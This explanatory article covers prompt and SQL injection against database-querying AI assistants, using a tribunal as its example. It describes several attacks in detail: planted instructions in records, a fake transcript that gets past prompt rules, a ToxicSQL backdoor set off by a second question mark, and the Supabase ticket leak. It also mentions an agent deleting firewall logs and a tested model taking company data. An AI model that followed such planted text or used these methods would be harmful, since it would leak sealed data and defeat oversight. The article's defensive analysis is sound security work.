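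The best-known SQL injection attack on governments began in May 2023, when the criminal group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, Progress Software's file-exchange program, to steal files from companies and public bodies. The victims included the motor-vehicle agencies of Louisiana and Oregon. Invicti's *SQL injection prevention cheat sheet* (2026) counts the attacks among the highest-profile breaches of recent years, though it dates them to 2024.

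The flaw was in a product those agencies had bought, so they could not have prevented the theft by writing better queries, and the attacks began before Progress released a fix. A court or agency that uses such a product can limit what attackers can steal by deleting each file from the transfer server as soon as the recipient has collected it.

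## Plain-language questions turned into database queries

A tribunal clerk who wants to know which eviction cases have waited longest for a hearing normally needs a report that a programmer wrote in advance. With text-to-SQL, a language model writes the query from the clerk's question and a description of the database's tables. The clerk no longer has to wait for a programmer, but anyone whose words reach the model can influence the query.

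### Why parameters are not enough

Suppose the clerk asks how many deposit cases have no hearing date. The model might write this:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM cases
WHERE type = 'deposit' AND hearing_date IS NULL
```

A program runs the query and passes the result back to the model, which writes a sentence for the clerk.

Parameterised queries require a programmer to fix the command in advance, but here the model chooses the tables, columns and conditions. Even if the program sends the word "deposit" separately as a value, the model could still write a command that lists every sealed file, and the database would run it as valid SQL from an authorised program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, explain that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating a new flaw itself.

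The attacker may be the person asking the question. Someone using a tribunal's public chatbot could ask for another party's address without knowing any SQL. The attacker may instead have typed text into a case record weeks earlier, which the model reads while answering a clerk's legitimate question.

If the program runs each query with the access rights of the person who asked, a hostile user gets only what they could already see. But when the hostile text is in a record, the query runs with the rights of the clerk who asked, and the clerk can usually see far more than the person who wrote the record.

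### Seven attacks on a job site's chatbot

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a test job site with a chatbot that answered questions using a table of users and a table of job adverts. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

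The researchers ran each attack 30 times on two versions of the chatbot. One could run a single query per question, and the other could run several.

| Attack | Source of the hostile text | Success, one query | Success, several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | User | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | User | 100% | 100% |
| List a whole table | User | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids it | User | 100% | 100% |
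| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | User | 100% | 100% |
| Replace the answer with a false one | Record | 100% | 60% |
| Change another user's email address | Record | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks were simple requests. For the next two, the researchers added rules to the chatbot's prompt. With a rule against changing data, the model refused a direct order to delete a table, but it complied when the request included a fake transcript in which it had already carried out the same order. A rule limiting users to their own data failed when the attacker claimed to be someone else.

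In the false-answer attack, a job advert contained a statement that there were no jobs, and the chatbot repeated this to a user who asked about the adverts. In the last attack, an advert contained instructions for the chatbot to replace another user's email address with the attacker's. This change could let the attacker take over the account through password recovery. The chatbot then answered the original question without mentioning the advert, so the user saw nothing unusual.

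The team tried the attacks on seven models, five of which were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and the open model Vicuna. All five were vulnerable to the attacks that got around a rule in the prompt and to the false-answer attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the email address in the last attack, but then revealed it in the answer or got stuck in a loop. The researchers could not make that attack work on GPT-4 in 2023 but succeeded in the 2025 conference version, so their earlier failure was weak evidence that GPT-4 was safe.

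For that version, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a rival toolkit. They also hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. A small model the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

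Two of the applications blocked some attacks by design. Dataherald's code rejected any command that changes data. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so a malicious record could not trigger a second one.

The results for particular models are now outdated, since all of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The team's later article still relies on tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no published repetition with 2026 models was found. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially between them, but they attacked the web requests a server makes rather than its database queries.

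Current models may well refuse more of these attacks, but a chatbot whose account can delete a table still depends on its model refusing every time. The later article *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) cites three catalogued flaws in toolkits of this kind. It also acknowledges that public reports of customers losing a database this way are rare, and suggests limited disclosure may be one reason.

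### What the defences stopped and what they cost

Pedro and colleagues added four defences to LangChain. The table shows which attacks each one stopped, and the average delay it added.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only queries that read data | Deleting or changing data, including the email attack | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Rewrite each query to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
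| Put the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Have a second model inspect the query results | The false answer and the email attack | About 0.4 seconds |

The first two defences are ordinary software, so a prompt cannot override their rules. Putting data in the prompt is a weaker defence unless the developer also removes the model's access to the table, because an attacker can still prompt the model to query it.

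Only the second model stopped the false answer. Checking or rewriting the clerk's query does not help against such an attack, because the query is harmless and the damage comes from the text it returns.

The second model's detection rate depended heavily on the information and instructions it received. GPT-3.5 caught 55 per cent of 60 malicious results when given only the results, 88 per cent when also given the user's question, and all of them when instructed to write out its reasoning first. The same changes lowered GPT-4's rate from 98 to 93 per cent. In a larger test, the final design caught 99.55 per cent of 1,120 malicious prompts, but the team had used a language model to generate many of these from the analysts' originals, so a new kind of attack could evade detection more often.

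It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. GPT-4 wrote those results, whereas real tribunal records contain arguments and demands, and such language made detectors unreliable on contracts. The delay may also be longer than the table shows. The conference paper gives 0.43 seconds per check, but its total of 64.15 seconds for 60 prompts works out at about 1.07 seconds each.

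### A model trained to write unsafe queries

An attacker who has already tampered with the model may not need to get any text into the prompt. *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToxicSQL, a method for planting a backdoor in a text-to-SQL model through its training data. The attacker downloads a free model, trains it further on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, and uploads it for others to use.

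Each poisoned example pairs a question containing a trigger with an unsafe query. The trigger can be as small as a second question mark, as in one example where a user asks which patients are aged between 12 and 60. The model writes the correct query but marks the age condition as a comment, which the database ignores, so the user receives the whole list of patients. Other unsafe queries add a condition that is always true, attach a second command that deletes a table, or make the database wait for hours.

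The attack succeeded 79.41 per cent of the time with only 0.44 per cent of the training data poisoned, or 44 examples in every 10,000. Lin and colleagues usually poisoned 4.47 per cent, and the highest success rate across their 60 poisoned models was 85.81 per cent. The models still worked well on questions without the trigger.

A court that wants to keep its records on its own machines might use a small downloaded model, which would expose it to this attack. A clerk could also set off the backdoor by accident. If one question in 200 ended with an extra question mark, an office that asked 100 questions a day would trigger the backdoor about every two days.

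*NLI4DB* (2025), a review of tools for querying databases in ordinary language, repeats advice from an earlier study of poisoned text-to-SQL models. That study advised developers to use recognised training datasets, get the model from a reputable source, and test it rigorously before connecting it to an application. The choice of source probably helps more than the tests, because a poisoned model passes any test that does not include its trigger. Lin and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. Limits in the database apply to whatever query the model writes, so they do not depend on finding the backdoor.

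### The support ticket that reached a Supabase database

In mid-2025, General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated an attack that used a hostile record in a database hosted by Supabase. In the set-up Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reaches the database through Supabase's connector, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software.

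One customer had sent a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant followed them and copied private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

The database had row-level security, which limits the records each user may see. But the assistant used an account called "service_role", which bypasses it. Supabase says in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its connector does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements can be true, but whether the data leaks depends on those privileges.

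Supabase says no customer has reported a leak through the connector. It offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from writing the stolen data into the ticket. The company considers prompt injection the main danger even in that mode, because the assistant can still read private data and reveal it in an answer.

Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands in the results, and had tested these warnings on weaker models. It reports that such measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an AI agent to a live database, but to use test data or anonymised copies instead. A software developer can do that, but a clerk looking up tomorrow's hearing list needs the real records.

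### A hostile note in a tribunal record

Suppose a man with a deposit dispute wants his former partner's new address, which is in a sealed eviction file. He sends the tribunal a message through the portal, asking about his hearing. Below the question, he adds an instruction for any AI system reading the message to find the address and copy it into the messages on his case, where he can read it. The next morning, a clerk asks the assistant to summarise all new messages.

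With **full access**, the assistant's account can read and change everything. If the model follows the note, it writes a query to find the address and a command to add it to the man's case. The clerk receives an ordinary summary, and the man logs in and reads the address.

**Read-only access** blocks the second command but not the first, so the address still ends up in the model's prompt. The model may then include it in the summary or in a draft reply to the man. The address now leaks only if the clerk sends that draft without noticing it.

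The database account itself has to be read-only. The AppSec Adventures blog post *A Simple PSQL MCP Server’s SQL Injection* (2025) relays a report about a connector that was advertised as read-only but accepted several commands at once. An attacker's text could end the read-only session and then delete data. The deletion would fail if the account had no permission to change data.

**Row-level security tied to the clerk.** In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, the tribunal could add this rule to its table of cases:

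```
CREATE POLICY clerk_cases ON cases
FOR SELECT
USING (EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM permissions p
  WHERE p.case_id = cases.case_id
    AND p.clerk = current_user))
```

For each row, the database checks whether the logged-in clerk has permission to see that case. If the clerk has no permission for the sealed file, no query the model writes will return anything from it. The table of addresses needs its own rule. Pedro and colleagues wrote in 2023 that database permissions apply only to whole tables, but PostgreSQL, which they used, has had row-level security since 2016.

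The clerk's identity must come from something the model cannot change. Some programs use one shared account and record the clerk's name in a session setting. If the model's SQL can change that setting, a hostile note could make the assistant change the name to a supervisor's. A separate database login for each clerk avoids this. That login also must not own the tables, because PostgreSQL normally exempts owners and administrators from these rules.

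If a supervisor who is allowed to open the sealed file asks for the same summary, the database will return the address. The tribunal could give supervisors a second login for routine work, without access to sealed cases.

None of these accounts stops the man from attacking the summary itself. He could use his note to tell the assistant to leave out a message from his landlord, which the clerk is allowed to read and the assistant has already retrieved. The database would have worked correctly, and the error would be in the model's summary.

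### Query templates

The tribunal can also make the structure of each query fixed again. Programmers write a set of templates, and the model only chooses one and supplies the values:

```
SELECT case_number, hearing_date
FROM cases
WHERE type = ? AND hearing_date < ?
```

Pedro and colleagues put this first in their recommendations to developers. A hostile note cannot add another table or turn this template into a command that deletes something. It can still make the model choose the wrong template or value, such as the former partner's name in a template that looks up addresses. Templates therefore still need row-level security.

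*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on data controls for AI agents, objects that developers would have to predict all the data future tasks will need. That requirement is a serious drawback for a data analyst, whose questions change every day. A tribunal's questions are more repetitive, so a few dozen templates might cover most of them, and staff could send the rest to a programmer.

### Restricted views

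A view is a saved query that users can search as if it were a table. The tribunal could create one that contains only case numbers, case types and hearing dates from unsealed cases, and let the assistant's account read only that view. Then no query the model writes will return an address.

A view does not protect the data it includes. If it has a column of messages from the parties, a hostile note in that column can reach the model. Leaving out free text removes that route but also prevents the assistant from summarising messages.

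Programmers also have to check whose rights a view uses. By default, a view in PostgreSQL reads its tables with the rights of the person who created it, so it may return rows that row-level security would hide from the clerk. In version 15 and later, programmers can make a view use the rights of the person asking.

### Checking a query before it runs

A checker examines the model's query before the database runs it. Searching the query for forbidden words is a poor way to check it. A filter that blocks "drop" would reject a search for messages about a drop in rent. It would also miss a query that begins with SELECT but calls a function that changes data.

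A better checker breaks the query into its grammatical parts, as the database does, and accepts only a single SELECT that uses approved tables, columns and functions. It can also require a row limit, and the database can stop any query that runs for more than a few seconds. These rules would block three of ToxicSQL's unsafe queries: the attached second command, the long wait and, if the checker rejects comments, the hidden condition. They would not necessarily catch a condition that is always true, because such a condition can be written in many ways.

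The checker can test what a query does but not why the model wrote it. A query for one party's address looks the same whether the clerk asked for the address or the model followed an instruction in the man's note. The checker can only compare the query with fixed rules, such as a rule that a summary request never needs the address table.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends checking queries after the model writes them, keeping audit logs, and letting users review and override queries in critical applications. Supabase advises developers to approve each action by hand, but warns that they will tire of this and that part of a command may be off the screen.

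Approval is harder for a clerk, who uses the assistant because they cannot write SQL. The checker could instead show a short plain-language notice, such as "This query reads addresses from a sealed case". Ordinary software should produce the notice from the parsed query, since a model that had followed the hostile note might describe its query as harmless. If notices appear only for sensitive tables, a clerk who asked for a summary of messages has good reason to stop on seeing one.

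## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Row-level security keeps an address sealed even after the model has followed a hostile note. Developers can protect the rest of an assistant in the same way by assuming that some injections will succeed and restricting what the model can do next. This assumption is realistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security, August 2026), cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), reports that attackers who adapt to published defences can get past them.

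### Patterns that suit case work

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility. A tribunal can accept this loss more easily than most organisations because its tasks are repetitive.

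In one design pattern, the model commits to a plan before it reads any documents. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to tell both parties about a new hearing date. The model plans two steps, reading the date and writing to the parties, and the software then refuses any other step. An instruction in the landlord's latest message cannot add a step, such as a deletion, but it might still change the wording of the letter. It might also change the recipient if the plan takes the address from the message, so the software should take addresses from the case record.

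The tools in the plan also have to be narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. An attacker can do much less with a tool that sends an approved letter to a party in the open case than with a general email tool.

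A second pattern, called map-reduce, has a separate copy of the model read each document. Each copy can return only a restricted answer, such as a date, a number or a yes or no, and another program combines the answers. In a résumé-screening tool built this way, a dishonest candidate can inflate their own years of experience but can't make the model reject everyone else. In the tribunal, the landlord's PDF could distort the facts extracted from it but not the reading of the tenant's evidence.

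Some tasks need longer answers than a date or a number. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model can use that label to tell the software to put the answer in a letter, without seeing the answer itself.

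The quarantined model can still follow an injected instruction while writing its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reply drafted this way could contain confidential data in invisible characters, or a new injection aimed at whoever receives it. For example, a landlord's instruction could reach the AI assistant of the tenant's lawyer through a letter from the tribunal.

The user of a public chatbot may be the attacker. The context-minimisation pattern turns the user's question into a database query, then deletes the question from the prompt before the model writes its answer. The user's words can't dictate how the model presents the result, but they can influence which records the software looks up, so access rules still matter.

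### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends the dual LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads the documents. If a clerk asked the assistant to send a list of the landlord's payments to the tenant's lawyer, the program might look like this:

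```
file = read_document(case, "landlord_upload")
payments = quarantined_model("List the payments", file)
send_letter(to = tenant_lawyer(case), text = payments)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and tracks the source of every value. The list of payments depends on the landlord's file, so it inherits that file's source and any limits on who may read it. Before the interpreter sends the letter, it checks this information against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending text derived from a sealed record to someone without permission to read that record.

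If the PDF contains an instruction to email the file to an outside address, the system does not send it, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no email tool. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as confining the system to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

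Even with this guarantee, the list of payments can be wrong, because the landlord's text can cause the quarantined model to omit one. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program accepts a late filing only when the quarantined model finds a good excuse, whoever writes the excuse has some control over the outcome. The protection against leaks also depends on someone having written the right policy.

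### What CaMeL costs and where its guarantee stops

AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, contains 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messages, along with planted injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 per cent) when not under attack. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) reports that CaMeL, tested with the small model GPT-4o mini, also stopped every attack and completed 48 per cent of the tasks.

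Both papers promote competing defences, and the SecureClaw test ran CaMeL through an adapter that may have affected its score. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest, though one of them helped to create CaMeL. The loss seems to shrink with better models. In their tests on a different benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

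CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the model has to write the program before it sees any results. The model needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't easily change the program when a result is unexpected. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed no tasks, according to *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. A legal researcher who follows one case to the next would run into this problem far more often than a clerk who sends hearing notices.

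The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But one of them pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

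Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction channel. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off all security policies for the tests, so the results show whether an injection could add an action but not whether it could leak data through a permitted one.

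A score of zero in such a test is, by itself, weak evidence for CaMeL, because GPT-5.5 also scored zero without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that result as general robustness, because stronger attacks that adapt to the target have worked against every frontier model tested in a large study. A better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design limits the model's actions even when an attack misleads the model.

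Other successors from 2026 give up some of this strictness to complete more tasks. SecureClaw lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and let a few attacks through. AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, can revise its plan during a task. With GPT-4o, it completed 51 per cent of the open-ended tasks and let 2 per cent of attacks through.

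*AGATE* (2026) describes approvals that the system uses up and a ledger of the actions it has taken. The paper found that tracing text by its content becomes difficult when an agent rewrites a value or somebody legitimately reuses a passage. Lawyers routinely reuse passages, so tracing by content may suit them less well than tracking each value from its source.

No court, law firm or public agency is publicly known to run CaMeL or any of these successors.

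### The tribunal assistant, redesigned

The invented tribunal may not need CaMeL. Most of its work consists of a few dozen tasks, such as summarising new evidence or sending a hearing notice, and programmers can write a fixed plan for each. The clerk picks a task, or a model matches the clerk's request to one. The clerk handles unusual requests by hand.

| Attack | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
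| SQL code in the upload form | Parameterised queries | A query that programmers overlooked |
| Hidden instruction in a PDF | An import program sets hidden text aside | Text that the program misses |
| Visible instruction in a PDF | A model without tools reads each document separately | A false or missing fact from that document |
| Request for another party's address | Access to the open case only, with sealed details in a separate table | An address in an ordinary document in the same case |
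| False law in the index | Official sources, selected by date | A late or mistaken official record |
| Order to send a file to an outsider | No general email or web tool, and a display that blocks outside addresses | Confidential text in a letter that the clerk approves |
| Order to change or delete a record | Read-only access for the model | A harmful change that the clerk approves |
| Backdoor in the model | A reputable supplier and the same limits on access | A misleading summary when the trigger appears |

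When the clerk opens the deposit case, the server gives the assistant temporary permission to read that case and cancels it when the clerk closes the file. The server must check the permission on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an attacker can exploit an old approval if the software checks access only at start-up. A law firm can use the same method to keep clients' matters separate.

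The original assistant searched for the landlord's other cases by copying a company name from the PDF. In the new design, ordinary software searches by the party's identification number from the case record and returns only a list of case numbers. Messages from those cases never enter the prompt, so the assistant can't detect whether the landlord gave a different account in another case. A clerk who suspects this has to open the other file.

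The import program keeps the original PDF and makes a separate copy of the visible text. One copy of the model reads the landlord's documents, and another reads the tenant's. For each invoice, the model must return the date, amount, supplier and a page reference, and the software rejects any answer with an empty field. The software then compares the dates with the end of the tenancy. The cleaner's invoice, dated two months before the tenant moved out, would trigger a warning even if the model's written summary omitted the date.

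An injected instruction could make the model return a false date, so the screen shows a picture of the relevant part of the page beside each field for the clerk to compare at a glance. This works for dates and amounts but not for arguments. If the landlord admits on page seven of the letter that the flat was clean, there may be no standard field for that admission.

The model can write the text of a letter, but it cannot call the separate program that sends it. That program sends letters only to parties named in the case record, and only after the clerk has approved the draft.

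The tribunal could introduce the new assistant in stages, first on closed cases, then for summaries in live cases, and only later for letters. The joint guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding as security controls mature, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

### When the reviewer sees only the summary

In the first version of the assistant, approval could not have caught the missing invoice date, because the clerk saw only the summary.

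Opening the original helps only if clerks do it often and read carefully. Suppose they open it in one case out of five and then notice a missing fact half the time. They will catch

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or one omission in ten. A second approver who reads the same summary would add almost nothing. Nor would a judge who relied on it at the hearing.

Besides the approval fatigue that Supabase warned about, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that lay users often rely too much on a program's output, and that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. The software should remove such characters before it displays a draft, then send exactly what the clerk saw.

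The assistant should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the right evidence when it does. It should ask before filing a document, sending a letter or deleting a record, because these actions are hard to undo. The joint guidance calls for human approval where an error would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the deletion of critical records as one of its examples. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, suggests a looser arrangement in which a system runs by itself while people watch and step in when needed. That may be adequate for sorting incoming documents but not for sending letters, because a person watching the system cannot recall a letter that has already disclosed an address.

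For a letter, the approval screen should show the full text, the attachments and the recipients, with links to the pages that support each statement of fact. The approval should cover only that version and allow it to be sent only once. For a deletion, the software can hide the record for 30 days before erasing it, so that a mistaken approval can be undone.

Law firms should also check the final PDF for hidden text before filing it. An AI assistant could copy hidden text from another document into a brief, and the lawyer who signed the brief would have to explain it to the judge.

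Random checks can catch some of what ordinary approval misses. If the tribunal picks 5 per cent of cases for a full reading, and a landlord uses the same trick in 20 cases, the chance that at least one of them gets a full reading is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. A tenant who tries it once faces only a 5 per cent chance. Managers can also remove a fact from the summaries of some closed cases, give them to clerks as an exercise and count how many notice. Without such a measurement, the tribunal does not know how much protection its approval step provides.

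### Records that make it possible to reopen a case

A conventional log might record that the assistant drafted a letter at 10:14 and that a clerk approved it at 10:16. Both entries would be true even if an injected instruction had changed the letter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem in which an attacker misuses a purchasing assistant's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

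The tribunal's log therefore has to connect each output with what the model read. For every run, it should keep:

- the original file and its cryptographic hash
- the extracted text and any hidden text that the import program set aside
- the complete prompt, including passages from the index
- the model version and its unedited answer
- every database query and result
- the clerk's changes and approval

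The assistant must not be able to alter this log. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Access to the assistant's log must also be strictly limited, because it will contain the tribunal's most sensitive documents in one place.

Martin (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue and breach security*, asks how long an organisation keeps records of what its tools did. In one incident he describes, an AI model under test took several hundred rows of data from a real company, and neither the company nor the laboratory noticed for three months. A log kept for 30 days would no longer have covered the incident. A tribunal should keep its logs at least until the time for appealing or reopening a decision has passed, though this may conflict with a rule requiring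 it to delete personal data sooner.

When staff discover an injected instruction, the log lets them trace its effects:

1. They block the document from further use and keep the original as evidence.
2. They search for every run in which the document, or a passage copied from it, entered a prompt.
3. They stop any letters that have not gone out.
4. Somebody who has not seen the affected summaries reads the original files and notes what a correct summary would have contained.
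5. The tribunal tells both sides what happened and gives them the evidence, so that they can ask for a new decision.

The second step must also cover unrelated cases where a search returned a decision quoting the landlord's passage. The fourth step relies on a person because rerunning the model without the hostile text would show only what the model might have written.

The tribunal can review the case without first proving that the injection changed the result. It should compare the summary with the file, and a material omission is enough reason to tell the parties. Its procedural rules determine whether it may then reopen a final decision. The tribunal should settle this before introducing the assistant, because even good logs are of little help to a tenant if no rule allows anyone to act on them.

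A tribunal can correct a deposit award, but it can't undo the disclosure of a sealed address to a violent former partner. The redesign therefore keeps sealed addresses away from the model altogether, rather than relying on approval or logs to protect them.

### Duties of suppliers, law firms and agencies

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides responsibility by role. Developers create or adapt an AI system, system operators put it into use, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of its data. A supplier of legal software is usually a developer. The tribunal is a system operator and, for its own case files, a data custodian. If it built its own assistant, it would also be a developer. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) includes legal research at a law firm among its example uses.

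Under the code, developers should tell operators about any security threat they cannot resolve. For a supplier of a case-management tool, prompt injection is such a threat. The Record reports that the NCSC has said no product or appliance can fully remove it, so a buyer should distrust a supplier that claims otherwise. Developers should also log changes to system prompts and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests.

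The code requires operators and developers to limit the system's access to what it needs for its function, and to create and test plans for incidents and recovery. Operators must test the system before launch and log what it and its users do. The code also says that they should be able to restore a "known good state". In a court, this has to include correcting affected judgments and recalling affected letters, because restoring a database does neither.

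Where human oversight is a safeguard, the code requires technical measures to support it. Showing the reviewer page images beside the extracted facts would meet that requirement, whereas an approval button under a summary hardly does.

The code is voluntary, even where it uses the word "shall". A court or firm can make its terms binding by putting them in the contract with the supplier. The most useful terms would give the customer:

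- complete logs in a format it can export
- advance notice of a new model and time to test it
- permission to test the product with hostile documents
- a deadline for the supplier to report incidents
- a way to switch off email, web access and other outside connections

Under the code, developers and operators should help users and other affected people after an incident, and contracts with users should document the process. The tenant in the deposit case has no such contract, so the tribunal needs to set out in its own procedures how it will inform and help the parties.

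American lawyers have duties they cannot pass to a supplier. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, require competence under Rule 1.1, and Martin notes that Comment 8 includes understanding the risks of technology. A lawyer should know which files an assistant can read and where it can send them, but need not know how the model calculates its next word. Martin suggests first listing every tool that holds a password to one of the firm's systems, browses the web for the firm or can save files.

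Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information, so whether a leak violates the rule depends on what the lawyer did beforehand. LLRX says that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism", which goes too far if it means that every leak is a violation. A firm that separated its clients' files and blocked automatic sending would have a much stronger defence than one that gave an agent the whole mailbox. LLRX recommends both precautions, along with read-only access, backups and renewed authorisation whenever an untrusted document contains instructions that would redirect a task.

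Rules 5.1 and 5.3 concern supervision. Martin argues that the duty under Rule 5.3 extends past the supplier that signed the contract to that supplier's own suppliers. In the summer's incidents, a mistake at one testing company affected two AI laboratories. A small firm can't inspect every subcontractor, but it can ask for a list of those that receive client data and refuse the product if its maker won't provide one.

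After a breach, ABA Formal Opinion 483 applies. Martin advises firms to decide in advance who declares an incident, when they must notify clients and authorities, and whether their insurance covers damage caused by their own software. Public agencies need to settle the same questions and decide who can switch the assistant off. The clerk who first notices a strange instruction in a petition should have that authority, at least for the case they are handling.
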